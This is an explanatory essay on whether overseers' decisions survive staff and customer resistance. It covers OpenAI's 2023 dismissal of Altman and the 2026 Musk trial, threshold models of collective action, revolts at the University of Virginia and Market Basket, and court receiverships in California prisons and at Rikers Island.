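Taylor and Summers had the law firm WilmerHale conduct the review. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board had acted without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

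McCauley testified that she worried Taylor, who commissioned the review with Summers, could not be disinterested about Altman, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence. Altman agrees with the lawyers' main finding. He told the jury that there had clearly been "a breakdown of trust" between him and the board.

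Toner and McCauley describe a loss of trust in Altman rather than a quarrel over a particular dangerous product. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). McCauley said the pattern worried her because the nonprofit's structure depended on management keeping the board informed, and the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

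These versions conflict less than they appear to. If directors learn about safety reviews mainly from the chief executive, and cannot believe the chief executive, they have a safety problem even when every product so far has been harmless. Four of McCauley's six incidents concern safety reviews or safety expertise on the board. But Murati called her own complaints "completely management related", and much of Sutskever's memo was about how Altman treated executives. Most likely, the directors lost trust in Altman for several reasons, and at least two of them thought the loss of trust especially serious because of their duty to oversee safety.

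The staff had almost no chance to consider that argument. Lightcap and Shear had told them that safety was not the reason, and although the board complained in its Sunday statement that Altman had undermined its ability to supervise the company, it gave no examples.

### What the board could draw on

The law was the directors' strongest support, but they had no higher authority to enforce their decision. Parts of their legal position were also uncertain. The law firm Foley & Lardner doubted that directors may let the company fail in order to put humanity's interests ahead of those of employees and investors. It also questioned whether the directors had informed themselves well enough to meet their duty of care.

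The mission might have helped the board more, since it was written into the charter and many employees had joined because of it. But the executives saw the company's survival as part of the mission, and the signers of the letter accused the board of having "undermined our mission and company". Platformer wrote that ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit "an afterthought" to most of the staff. Barnard would have predicted this of people who had learned the organization's purpose from their daily work.

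The board relied heavily on Sutskever, a respected scientist, for expertise, and lost his support on Monday. His standing might not have been enough anyway, because knowing machine learning does not help much in judging whether an executive lied. Toner and McCauley were less familiar to the staff. Sutskever remembered seeing McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings, and he thought Toner had attended only some of those meetings in person.

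The board was weakest on procedure. Altman got no hearing, and he testified that he was given little justification beyond the complaint about candor (Quartz, 2026). Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". Employees who could not judge the evidence could still see how the board had acted, and they made that a main complaint in their letter.

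The directors also lacked outside allies. They had given Microsoft no time to consider its position, and it was soon preparing to hire the people they needed to keep. Their decision lasted only five days, too short a time to produce any results.

### Competing explanations of the failure

Many observers blame the board's secrecy. Before the vote, Sutskever had a reason for it, since he expected Altman to stop the discussions if he heard of them. That reason no longer applied after the vote, but the directors still gave no examples. They may have wanted to protect their sources, since most of the screenshots had come from Murati, whom they had just put in charge.

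Fuller disclosure might have kept some employees from signing, but evidence suggests it would not have been enough. In the early hours of Monday, Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" he could not be chief executive. She knew more about the case against him than almost anyone, yet she was still the first to sign the letter. Platformer judged that the board could not have won even if it had communicated well.

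Murati's behavior fits better with the view that the board failed because it had not prepared a successor. The directors gave her the job although she had not committed to defending their decision, and she soon rehired Altman. They then turned to an outsider whom the staff had no reason to follow. If Murati had told the staff on Friday that she supported the dismissal and had helped bring it about, some of them would surely have hesitated. Toner clearly thinks so, though she has an interest in sharing the blame. Murati, by contrast, said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, 凤凰网科技 reported.

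Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his return was the surest way to revive the share sale. The prospect of jobs at Microsoft also made the threat to resign easier to make, although nobody has shown how many signers knew that Microsoft might pay for their equity. Sutskever's reversal is harder to explain by money. He held about $4 billion in vested shares at the time, but testified that he had not been concerned about losing them. By his own account, he reversed himself to save the company. He could have sincerely believed this and also profited from it, so his testimony cannot settle whether money influenced him.

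Loyalty to Altman is just as hard to measure, because loyalty and financial interest gave employees reason to act the same way. Hundreds of them posted hearts or "OpenAI is nothing without its people" online, and Brockman resigned before anyone had offered him another job. Yet a public letter that nearly everyone is signing puts pressure on holdouts, so the final count overstates how many were loyal to Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed after documenting his faults at length, and said they feared the loss of the company.

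The remaining explanation is that the board had weak grounds for dismissing Altman. Sutskever's failure to check the claims in his memo supports this, as does WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not require removal. But the employees had not seen the memo, so its flaws cannot have turned them against the board. If weak evidence mattered, it probably did so indirectly, by making the directors reluctant to publish a case that Altman's lawyers and colleagues could discredit. Murati's later testimony suggests that at least one of the charges, about the review of GPT-4 Turbo, would have withstood scrutiny.

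The lack of a committed successor and the refusal to give examples probably hurt the board most in the first two days. Microsoft's offer then made the threat to leave credible to people with very different motives. The directors had not anticipated any of this. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

### What remained, and what the trial decided

The dismissal did badly on all three tests of whether an overseer's action lasts. Altman formally lost his post, but no successor had the staff's cooperation, and the first worked to bring him back. Of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Sutskever left the company in May 2024. The effects that outlasted the old board were modest, chiefly the outside review and the removal of Altman and Brockman as directors. Altman returned to the board in March 2024 without Brockman.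 Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors seemed to her to lack their predecessors' safety experience.

In the 2026 trial, Musk claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity toward profit, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, the for-profit company unwound, and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The trial did not reconsider the board's decision to dismiss Altman, but the events of November 2023 served as evidence about his honesty and the nonprofit's control of the company.

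On 18 May 2026 the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the judge dismissed the claims as too late, neither she nor the jury ruled on whether Altman had misled the directors or whether they had good enough grounds to dismiss him.

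## How staff and customers reverse a lawful decision

A threat to leave works only if enough people join it, so each person wants to know what the others will do before committing. Economists call this a coordination problem. It helps explain how a workforce can seem to accept a decision on Friday and openly revolt by Monday, even though few people have changed their minds.

### How a revolt spreads

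In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two actions, such as striking and working, in which each person's costs and benefits depend on how many others make the same choice. He defined a person's threshold as the share of the group that the person must see join before joining too, which is the point where the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived costs. A strike is riskier to join when few others have, so Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

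He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1 and will join once one other person is rioting, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, yet a newspaper would describe a mob of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other.

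In general, let r(t) be the share of the group that has joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops where F(r) = r. The altered crowd can settle at one rioter or at 100, because nobody has a reason to leave once everyone has joined. The economist Thomas Schelling found at about the same time that a group can have several stable outcomes, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*.

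Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A single resignation may be enough to start a revolt against an overseer who hears no complaints, and a letter that nearly everyone signs may have begun with a handful of people who felt strongly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that such small differences between groups affect the outcome less when people behave a little randomly. If one of the two people with threshold 2 joins on a whim, the stalled riot restarts and spreads to everyone. A single gap in the thresholds is therefore unlikely to protect a board for long.

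### One employee's decision to sign

An employee's threshold might come from a simple rule. Suppose colleagues are passing around a letter that threatens resignation unless the board reverses a decision. Let b be the private gain from having signed if the revolt succeeds, such as colleagues' respect or a reinstated boss's gratitude. Let c be the private loss from having signed if it fails, such as a lost job. If p is the chance of success, signing is worth pb − (1 − p)c more than not signing, which is positive when p exceeds c/(b + c).

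The numbers in the table are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| Employee's situation | b | c | Signs if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other job offer | 50 | 200 | 0.80 |
| Outside job offer | 50 | 10 | 0.17 |
| No other offer, little pressure from colleagues | 10 | 200 | 0.95 |
| Outside offer, little pressure from colleagues | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |

If employees take the chance of success to be roughly the share of colleagues who have signed, these cut-offs are Granovetter's thresholds. In a company where everyone's cut-off is 0.80, a letter signed by a fifth of the staff gains no more signatures. Once everyone has an outside offer, the rest of the staff sign the same letter, which is why Microsoft's promise of jobs for all of OpenAI's staff was so powerful. The loss c may also shrink as more people sign, because a board can dismiss five signers more easily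 than 500.

Gains that everyone shares do not appear in the rule. If reversing the decision would save the company, an employee who did not sign benefits as much as one who did. This shared gain, G, adds pG to the value of both signing and not signing, so it cancels out. By this reasoning, the share sale at OpenAI better explains why employees wanted the revolt to succeed than why each of them signed.

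The exception is a person whose signature noticeably raises the chance of success. If it raises that chance by d, the cut-off falls to (c − dG)/(b + c). Suppose G is 1,000 and there is no outside offer. An ordinary employee who raises the chance by a tenth of a percentage point still has a cut-off of about 0.80, but a well-known executive who raises it by five percentage points has a cut-off of 0.60. Senior people may therefore sign early for the company's sake, and their signatures then raise everyone else's estimate of p.

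The rule leaves out people who sign because they think it is right, whatever the odds. Counting a clear conscience as part of b would include them, but the rule would then fit almost any behavior, because nobody can measure a clear conscience.

### The University of Virginia, 2012

Staff and customers have also reversed decisions by boards outside AI. The next two cases are useful comparisons because each board had formal power over a popular leader and faced people who could withhold their work, money or business, though neither board was acting for safety.

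On 8 June 2012, the University of Virginia's governing board, the Board of Visitors, obtained President Teresa Sullivan's resignation. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) reported that the board did not explain its specific grounds to Sullivan, her senior administrators, the faculty or the students. According to Religion & Politics, which summarized the Washington Post, the reported reason was a fear that she "was moving too slowly" on the university's financial and academic problems. The board's head, Helen Dragas, defended the decision and listed ten reasons in one statement, but only after the protest had begun.

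Professors with tenure could oppose the board with little risk to their jobs, which fits Granovetter's remark about strikes. They could also find work elsewhere. The Washington Times (2012) mentioned other universities "looking to poach disaffected professors", and the university lost at least one well-known computer scientist, William Wulf, as well as wealthy donors and a member of the board. Students risked almost nothing by demonstrating.

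The board also had no successor in place. Sullivan was due to stay until 15 August, so she was still president while her support grew. The interim president the board had named said he would wait for its next vote before continuing to negotiate terms, according to the Associated Press' *U.Va. reinstates ousted president after outcry* (2012). The governor also threatened to fire the entire board, the Associated Press reported, and the university's accrediting agency began paying attention, according to the AAUP.

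On 26 June the board voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan, ending what the University of Virginia's *Sullivan Reinstated, and Attention Turns To Challenges Ahead* calls "17 days of tumult". Dragas presided over the meeting, according to the University of Virginia Board of Visitors' *Minutes of the Special Meeting of the Full Board of Visitors* (2012). Some members may have joined the majority without having come to admire Sullivan, since a director who expected to lose the vote had little to gain from opposing it.

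### Market Basket, 2014

Market Basket is a New England supermarket chain owned by the Demoulas family. In 2014 it had 71 stores and 25,000 non-union employees. Arthur T. Demoulas, the chief executive since 2008, kept prices low, paid generous bonuses and thought he rarely needed the board's permission. A rival branch of the family, led by his cousin, won control of the board when a relative switched sides.

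In July 2013, as the board prepared to consider removing Demoulas, nearly every store director warned the board, including its new majority, in writing that removing him would "cause significant damage to this company" (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015, *We Are Market Basket*). The board fired him on 23 June 2014 and replaced him with two outsiders, a former finance chief of the Albertsons supermarkets and a former president of the electronics chain Radio Shack. It also dismissed two vice presidents, who had worked at the company for 55 and 48 years, by email. Two other senior managers quit within a day.

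On 18 July most of the 200 head-office staff, 300 warehouse workers and 65 truck drivers walked out. These groups made up little more than 2% of the workforce, but deliveries stopped without them. The board fired eight managers it believed were leading the protest. Store employees picketed in their free time, so they could join without losing pay. A sign at one store read "Help us. Boycott us." Customers taped receipts from competing supermarkets to the windows, which showed passers-by how many others had joined the boycott.

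The protesters had no legal protection, and those who walked out went without pay for six weeks. More than 1,500 donors gave $93,000 in the first three weeks to help the warehouse workers and drivers, but this reduced their financial loss only slightly. Low prices and good benefits were shared gains, so by the signing rule a selfish employee would have kept working and let others fight for them. Private motives probably helped, since many employees had relatives and old friends at the company and few would have wanted to face them after failing to support the protest. But loyalty to Demoulas seems to have mattered in its own right.

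The replacement executives promised no major changes, but employees still feared that the owners would sell the company and that higher prices and lower pay would follow. The board may have made that promise harder to believe by voting in 2013 to pay shareholders $300 million, or 60% of the company's spare cash.

Accounts differ on how spontaneous the revolt was. Ton and colleagues describe a broad coalition of managers, clerks, drivers, suppliers and customers. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a Delaware court ruling on a later dispute, Laster (2026) found that Demoulas led the walkout while keeping "plausible deniability". Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the other side of the family fired him. Both accounts can be right, because an organizer can recruit the first few participants and still depend on thousands of others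 to follow.

The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. In August, Demoulas and his three sisters agreed to buy out their cousins for $1.6 billion, and he returned as chief executive. The revolt made the company so costly to keep that the owners behind the board agreed to sell, and it succeeded partly because a buyer was ready.

### Market Basket, 2025

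Demoulas later fell out with his sisters, who together held about 61% of the shares. They felt he excluded them from the business, and between 2019 and 2023 they put three independent directors on the five-member board. Demoulas refused to give the new directors his phone number and told them he did not use email.

In August 2024, the three directors gave Demoulas a written list of five issues. They wanted budgets, a chance to approve large projects in advance, presentations from other senior managers, no celebration of the 2014 boycott, and a successor from outside the next generation of the family. He made no real progress on any of these. In January 2025, he went around the boardroom asking each director whether they would fire him.

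The directors then began to prepare. Their future chair, Jay Hachigian, asked a possible interim chief executive whether he would serve if needed. Hachigian and another director also asked a recently retired executive whether staff would walk out, and he doubted it. In April they heard from two sources that Demoulas's lieutenants were pressing store managers to "choose sides". They also learned that, without telling the board, he had paid employees $15 million in thanks for their support in 2014.

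The three directors hired lawyers and public relations firms, and formed a committee that excluded a director they expected to warn Demoulas. On 28 May they suspended him, his top lieutenants, his two children and his brother-in-law, all on full pay. They announced the suspensions the same day and told reporters of "credible allegations" that those suspended were planning a walkout. Existing executives took over daily operations.

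Demoulas fought back with a publicity campaign. A website posted the directors' and sisters' contact details, and some of them received death threats. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company properties to rally staff until a court ordered them to stop. In August a newspaper column called for a boycott, and Demoulas's campaign promoted it. The court's account of these months records no walkout. The board dismissed Demoulas on 9 September and made the finance chief interim chief executive.

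On 20 April 2026, Laster ruled that the directors had acted lawfully and in good faith. The company's bylaws let them dismiss Demoulas without cause, so the trial was about whether they had used that power fairly. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a court normally defers to independent directors who inform themselves and act in good faith. Demoulas argued that the directors had served his sisters rather than the company and had relied on rumors, but Laster held that they could rationally act on the reports they had. *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, adds that directors may remove a chief executive without warning as long as they don't actively deceive anyone.

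The directors' conduct had flaws. One director told a newspaper that Demoulas had reportedly said he would rather "burn it all down" than lose control, but the director admitted at trial that he could not remember his source. The investigators who concluded that Demoulas had probably organized a walkout plan worked for the law firm that represented the directors. But they interviewed 24 current and former employees, and Demoulas never disputed their conclusions.

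### Why the second removal held

| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners behind the board | Cousins with a bare majority, who agreed to sell | Sisters with about 61% |
| Replacement | Two outsiders | Existing executives, then the finance chief |
| Demoulas's closest managers | Board fired two by email; others quit | Board suspended them on full pay |
| Action against suspected organizers | After the walkout began | Before any walkout |
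| Result | Demoulas back in about nine weeks | Removal upheld in court |

Ownership is a better explanation than the ruling for why staff stayed at work in the summer of 2025. The ruling came seven months after the dismissal, so it cannot explain their decision. In 2014 a revolt could end with Demoulas buying control, but in 2025 the sisters already had control and supported the directors. An employee considering a walkout therefore had good reason to think it would fail, which means a low p in the signing rule.

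The suspensions may have mattered as much. They removed the people most likely to lead a walkout before one could begin. Two of those suspended defied an order not to contact employees, but by then other familiar managers were running the company and keeping the business going, so employees had less reason to fear for it. The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive, and the retired executive who doubted that staff would walk out may simply have been right about their mood.

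### What a board can change beforehand

A board has the most influence over a revolt before it announces anything, when it can find a successor who has agreed to serve and whom staff already trust to run the organization. At Virginia the successor was still negotiating, and at Market Basket in 2014 the two successors were strangers to the staff and had no record at the company. A revolt is also less likely to succeed if the organization keeps functioning, because the board can wait.

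Explaining the reasons early seems to conflict with the need for secrecy, since a warning gives opponents time to organize. The 2025 directors managed both by giving Demoulas their complaints in writing nine months before they acted, while keeping their plan to suspend him secret. When they announced the suspension, they could point to a documented history, which matters because undecided employees need a reason that they can repeat to colleagues and that withstands checking.

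A board also needs to know whether the people above it support its decision. The sisters removed directors who sided with Demoulas, and Virginia's governor could threaten the directors there. A board without the backing of an owner or a public authority has to seek support from major customers, investors or partners before a rival offers them an alternative.

Timing affects who can organize. Virginia's board planned to keep its president for two months after announcing her departure, so she was still in office when her supporters organized. Market Basket's directors fired the suspected ringleaders in 2014 after hundreds of people had committed to the protest, and the dismissals gave the protesters another grievance.

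The cost of leaving is the hardest thing to change. Threatening to punish signers raises c, but it may also convince staff that the board is their enemy, and it doesn't deter people with other job offers. A board could instead try to lower b, for instance by holding a confidential staff vote so that nobody signs just to be seen signing. Making some pay conditional on staying also raises the cost of leaving, but if that pay is in shares, it gives employees another reason to resist any order that might reduce the company's value.

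### When the revolt is right

A board that learns to defeat revolts may also defeat justified ones. The AAUP's *The Removal and Reinstatement of UVA's President* blamed the crisis at Virginia on overseers who had failed "to understand the institution over which they presided". The AAUP represents professors, so it was not neutral, but the board unanimously reversed its own decision, which makes the AAUP's finding hard to dismiss. If professors understand a university better than its board does, their refusal to go along with a decision is evidence that the board has made a mistake.

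Market Basket's employees also seem to have judged Demoulas's management well in 2014. The company grew to 90 stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue under him, and Laster found that the boycott increased customers' loyalty. Even a director who later voted to dismiss Demoulas had given him an A for running the business. But employees saw little of how he treated the board, and that problem returned. They could be right about his skill as a grocer while the directors were right about his resistance to oversight. In a safety dispute, staff may likewise know a great deal about whether the company can survive an order but much less about the risks to people outside it.

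The number of signatures is a poor guide to whether a revolt is right, because late signers reveal little about what they think. People who object early, alone and at some personal risk reveal more, although they may also have more to gain. Market Basket's store directors had worked at the company for an average of 34 years when they warned the board in 2013. They risked their jobs to make a specific prediction before there was a revolt to join, and it came true a year later.

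## Receivers who run an institution by court order

The employees who defeated the OpenAI board could take their work elsewhere. A threat to quit has little force in a jail, because the city cannot close it when officers dislike a judge's order, and the prisoners cannot leave. Staff and managers who oppose a court-appointed receiver can resist more quietly, by carrying out orders badly or keeping the receiver from finding out what is going on. But unlike the OpenAI directors, a receiver has a judge who can punish defiance.

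The Brennan Center's *What's Next in the Federal Court Takeover of Rikers Island* (2025) counts only 14 cases since 1979 in which an American court put a receiver in charge of all or part of a jail, prison or juvenile detention system.

### How a court displaces an institution's managers

The process begins when prisoners sue, claiming that the government is violating their constitutional rights. If they win, the judge orders specific changes. Often the government settles before trial and accepts a consent judgment, a negotiated set of promises that the court can enforce like any other order. Judges commonly appoint a monitor at this stage to report on progress.

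If the government fails to keep its promises, the judge issues more detailed orders. If the failures continue, the prisoners' lawyers can ask the judge to hold the government in civil contempt, which means finding that it disobeyed clear orders without making a reasonable effort to comply. A contempt finding is usually the last step before a receivership, in which the judge names a receiver and lists the powers that pass to that person.

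Congress limited these remedies in the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996. An order about prison conditions must be narrowly drawn, go no further than necessary to correct the violation, and use the least intrusive means of doing so. The judge must give substantial weight to any harm the order would cause to public safety. After two years the government can ask the court to end the order, and the judge must do so unless a violation is continuing. Only a panel of three judges can order a state to reduce its prison population.

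These limits affect the details of a receiver's job. New York City argued that under the Act it should regain control of each area of its jails almost as soon as it complied there. Judge Laura Taylor Swain refused, citing an "unfortunate cycle of small progress followed by regression", but she reduced the sustained compliance required from three reporting periods to two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. An appeals court had earlier sent the Hinds County jail receivership in Mississippi back to the trial judge to show that its terms were narrow enough.

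Most courts decide whether to appoint a receiver by asking seven questions from the California prison case. The table pairs six of them with Swain's findings about New York.

| What the judge asks | What Swain found in New York |
|---|---|
| Do people face grave harm or immediate danger? | Yes, every day, including jail staff |
| Have milder measures failed? | Nine years of orders and monitoring had not reduced the danger |
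| Would further orders bring only confrontation and delay? | Yes, while the managers answered mainly to politicians |
| Can the current leaders turn things around in a reasonable time? | No |
| Have they acted in bad faith? | At times the circumstances suggested it |
| Is the institution wasting its resources? | Yes, the jails were "at the same time overstaffed and underserved" |

The remaining question is whether a receiver would provide a fairly quick and efficient remedy. Fourteen very different cases are not much evidence for predicting that.

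### California's prison medical care

California prisoners sued over their medical care in 2001. The state settled the next year but had made little progress by 2005. Judge Thelton Henderson heard evidence from medical experts and found that, on average, one prisoner died needlessly every six to seven days. The Supreme Court later described several such deaths in *Brown v. Plata* (2011), including that of a prisoner with constant and extreme chest pain who waited eight hours for a doctor.

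In February 2006 Henderson appointed Robert Sillen, who had run the public hospitals of Santa Clara County. Sillen received all of the state corrections secretary's powers over medical care, and the secretary lost them for as long as the receivership lasted. Sillen could hire and dismiss staff, set budgets and sign contracts. If a state law or a union contract stood in his way, he could ask Henderson to waive it.

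Sillen used these powers combatively. He got Henderson to waive state pay rules so he could pay doctors and nurses much more, and he attacked state officials in public. He also threatened to take the money he needed straight from the state treasury. In January 2008 Henderson replaced him with J. Clark Kelso, a law professor whom governors had brought in before to repair troubled state agencies. Henderson credited Sillen with real progress but thought the next stage needed someone who would collaborate more with the state.

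Kelso's better manners did not make the state more willing to hand over billions of dollars during a budget crisis in his first years as receiver. By August 2008 he was asking Henderson to hold Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger and the state controller in contempt for failing to provide $8 billion for new medical facilities. In early 2009 the state asked Henderson to end the receivership. Henderson refused, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2010, ruling that the Prison Litigation Reform Act does not forbid receivers.

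The figures on deaths don't clearly favor either man. Doctors working for the receivership reviewed each year's deaths and judged whether better care would have prevented them. They classed 18 deaths as likely preventable in 2006 but only three in 2007, Sillen's one full year. Over the same period, "possibly preventable" deaths rose from 48 to 65, so the reviewers may have become more cautious about using the stronger label. The two categories together came to 66 deaths in 2006, 68 in 2007 and 66 in 2008, then fell to 46 in 2009.

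Later improvement in California's prison medical care owed a lot to a decision that no receiver could have made. The prisons held nearly twice as many people as they were built to hold, and a panel of three judges ordered the state to reduce the population to 137.5% of capacity. The Supreme Court upheld that order in 2011. Prison doctors then had fewer patients, and the state was also spending far more on medical care, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from good management.

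Kelso's approach probably mattered most when he returned control of medical care to the prisons. These transfers depend on local managers who want the job and will admit to problems, and managers are less likely to be willing if the receiver insults them. In July 2015 Folsom State Prison became the first to regain control. Before each transfer, the state's inspector general examines the prison's care, and the receiver then decides whether the prison is ready. He can take control back if care gets worse. By 2020 about half of California's prisons had regained control.

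Yet the Brennan Center noted that the receivership was still active in August 2025, more than 19 years after it began. Kelso also benefited from following Sillen, because state officials already knew that Henderson would waive their rules if they refused to cooperate. The two styles may have worked better in that order than either would have alone, though a single case can't show this.

### From settlement to takeover at Rikers Island

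Most of New York City's jails are on Rikers Island. Detainees there brought a class action over violence by officers, and federal prosecutors started their own suit in 2014, according to JURIST's *US federal court strips New York City of control over Rikers Island*. The city settled in 2015 and accepted a monitor, Steve Martin.

Swain issued three more orders in 2020 and 2021. When they brought no meaningful improvement, the city wrote its own plan with Martin's support, and Swain made it binding in June 2022. A year later, Martin found that the city had made no substantial progress on the plan. Swain issued five more orders in 2023, and that December she held the city in contempt for the first time.

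The second contempt ruling, in November 2024, was much broader, covering 18 provisions of four earlier orders. Swain found that the city had made "only half-hearted, inconsistent efforts" for nine years, and that rates of violence, self-harm and death were worse than when it had settled. In a May 2025 order, she said she would appoint a remediation manager (Associated Press, *Judge strips NYC of full authority over Rikers Island, citing ‘unprecedented’ violence*, 2025). The city asked her to reconsider, and she refused that October.

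The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, argued that the city was best placed to fix its own jails. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and largely supported a takeover. Later that month, Swain chose Nicholas Deml from more than two dozen applicants, according to Kaye's *Federal judge appoints former Vermont DOC boss to take over Rikers Island*. Deml, a former CIA officer, had run Vermont's prisons from 2021 to 2025. Those prisons held about 1,550 people, less than a quarter of the number at Rikers, so he had relevant expertise but had never managed anything this large. He also had no history with New York's officers.

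The officers' union had opposed any form of receivership. When Deml was about to start work at the end of March, a union spokesperson said its members were taking "a wait-and-see approach", according to City & State's *With new leadership, advocates are daring to hope for change at Rikers*.

### The hiring of Sarena Townsend

The union stopped waiting when Deml took over staff discipline. In May 2026 he merged the jails' scattered investigation units into one division that reports to his team, and he hired Sarena Townsend to run it. The division inherited the largest caseload of use-of-force investigations in the country, according to Kaye's *Court-appointed manager to take over troubled Rikers misconduct investigations*.

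In December 2025, in one example of the cases such investigators deal with, officers were escorting a man in handcuffs and leg shackles when he fell and began to convulse. Several thought he was faking and told him to get up. Another officer went into a closet, out of sight of the cameras, covered the sole of his boot with pepper spray, then came back and put it in front of the man's face.

The union had celebrated Townsend's dismissal in 2022, calling her a "puppet" of the monitor. In a June 2026 letter to Swain, Kaye reports, the union accused her of returning to "exact revenge". It pointed out that she had called the union "corrupt" on social media and, as a private lawyer, had represented clients who were suing the jails. An investigator who has publicly insulted the union could well look biased to its members, and Deml must have known that the appointment would provoke them. In her favor,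 Martin had called her "highly competent" in 2021, and he later found that investigations got worse after she left.

The union had little leverage because it is not a party to the lawsuit and could write to Swain only as a "friend of the court", an outsider offering an opinion. Officers have some protection against the bias it alleged, because Townsend's division only recommends discipline. Deml and the city's correction commissioner, Stanley Richards, make the final decisions together. In July Deml filed a plan that kept the new division and called for a proper staffing plan for it.

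### The September directive

Richards had seemed a natural ally for Deml. He had been a prisoner on Rikers, had later led a large charity for people leaving jail, and had served on the city's Board of Correction. Before starting work, he and Deml had talked about their "partnership". In June 2026 Martin reported "a positive shift" in how the department dealt with his team.

On the evening of 1 September, Richards's chief of staff sent senior jail officials a list of instructions to carry out "right away". The officials were not to share any "idea, strategy, or work" with Deml, Martin or City Hall until they had briefed Richards, and they were to take minutes of every conversation with the court's two teams and send the minutes to a deputy commissioner. The next day the chief of staff told officials to hold off on the minutes until the senior leaders could discuss this. According to Martin,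 another official had warned that if his team found out the department was tracking these conversations, "it will be bad".

Martin's team found out through an anonymous tip. Martin wrote to Swain that the directive was "extraordinary" and that, whatever its intent, few actions in his ten years as monitor had done so much to obstruct the flow of information. Kaye reports in *Rikers monitor rips DOC leadership over ‘grave concerns’ about transparency* that Deml rescinded the directive immediately. He ordered the department to tell its staff clearly that they must speak openly with both teams. He also had the official in charge of complying with the court's orders report to the department's chief lawyer instead of to Richards's first deputy.

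Swain issued an order a week after receiving Martin's letter. She pointed out that the department had to consult Martin at least three weeks before introducing a new policy, and had not done so. The directive also seemed to conflict with her earlier orders, which gave Martin's team "unencumbered, direct access" to every employee, including the right to talk to them without a supervisor present. Deml's team had "unlimited access". Swain called this access "indispensable" and warned the department about its obligations.

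Margo Schlanger, a University of Michigan law professor who has served as a court-appointed monitor, told Kost that if everything goes through the commissioner, the monitor gets "a tilted, packaged, edited view" and cannot check whether the officers' experience matches what their superiors describe. Martin said the directive would probably have stopped staff from reporting the directive itself. He learned of it only because somebody in the department thought he should know, or at least was willing to help him.

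Richards may have had an innocent motive. The directive covered City Hall as well as the court's teams, which suggests that he wanted to control what his subordinates were promising. Over the summer Martin had criticized the department's leaders for failing to coordinate, and a briefing rule was an obvious, if clumsy, response. Even Martin accepted that written records of the meetings could help. But the warning that "it will be bad" shows that at least one senior official expected the court to view the plan badly.

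Richards kept his job. Deml can give him orders but cannot dismiss him, and the mayor's spokesman expressed "complete confidence" in him. Richards quickly tried to repair relations and promised to address Martin's concerns.

The department had gone through a similar cycle before. In its November 2023 *Status Report*, the Nunez Monitoring Team complained to Swain of "persistent interference, obstruction, and lack of transparency". Mayor Adams appointed a new commissioner, Lynelle Maginley-Liddie, that December, and by February 2024 the team was praising her openness. By 2025 it was accusing her department of trying to limit its access to information (Kaye, *New Rikers leadership earns praise, but violence persists, report says*). Richards went from praise to censure in about three months. The job itself probably pushes commissioners toward secrecy, because they answer to a mayor for jails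 whose failures a monitor will report to a judge, though the city may instead keep picking the wrong people.

### Conditions in late 2026

Deml's position was secure throughout this dispute, but the jails were still extremely dangerous. Between January and May 2026, prisoners set 130 fires and got into 2,978 fights, according to the Remediation Management Team. On an early visit, Deml's team walked into a housing unit full of smoke, where an officer looked around and shrugged. In another incident, an officer left his unit unsupervised for more than three minutes. Prisoners surged through an unlocked pantry into the unit next door, and nearly 30 people fought with broomsticks and mop buckets.

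Officers often leave their posts, although staying there is one of the most basic rules of their job. *Oversight board finds pattern of lax supervision in 4 Rikers deaths* (Kost, 2026) reports that the city's Board of Correction investigated four deaths from spring 2026 and found that some officers had skipped required rounds, left their posts for long stretches or kept inaccurate logbooks. This fits Barnard's view that an order has authority only if subordinates accept it. The violations are spread across shifts and nobody openly refuses to follow the rules, so a judge has no single act of defiance to punish.

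In his September report, Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026), Martin wrote that the constitutional violations continued and in some cases "may have worsened". The department could not reliably say where all its staff were assigned. Supervision was mostly too poor to guide officers toward better practice, and few leaders had enough experience of running a jail day to day. Martin thought the leaders were starting too many projects at once and urged them to concentrate on a few basics, such as knowing where officers are, keeping doors locked and supervising prisoners.

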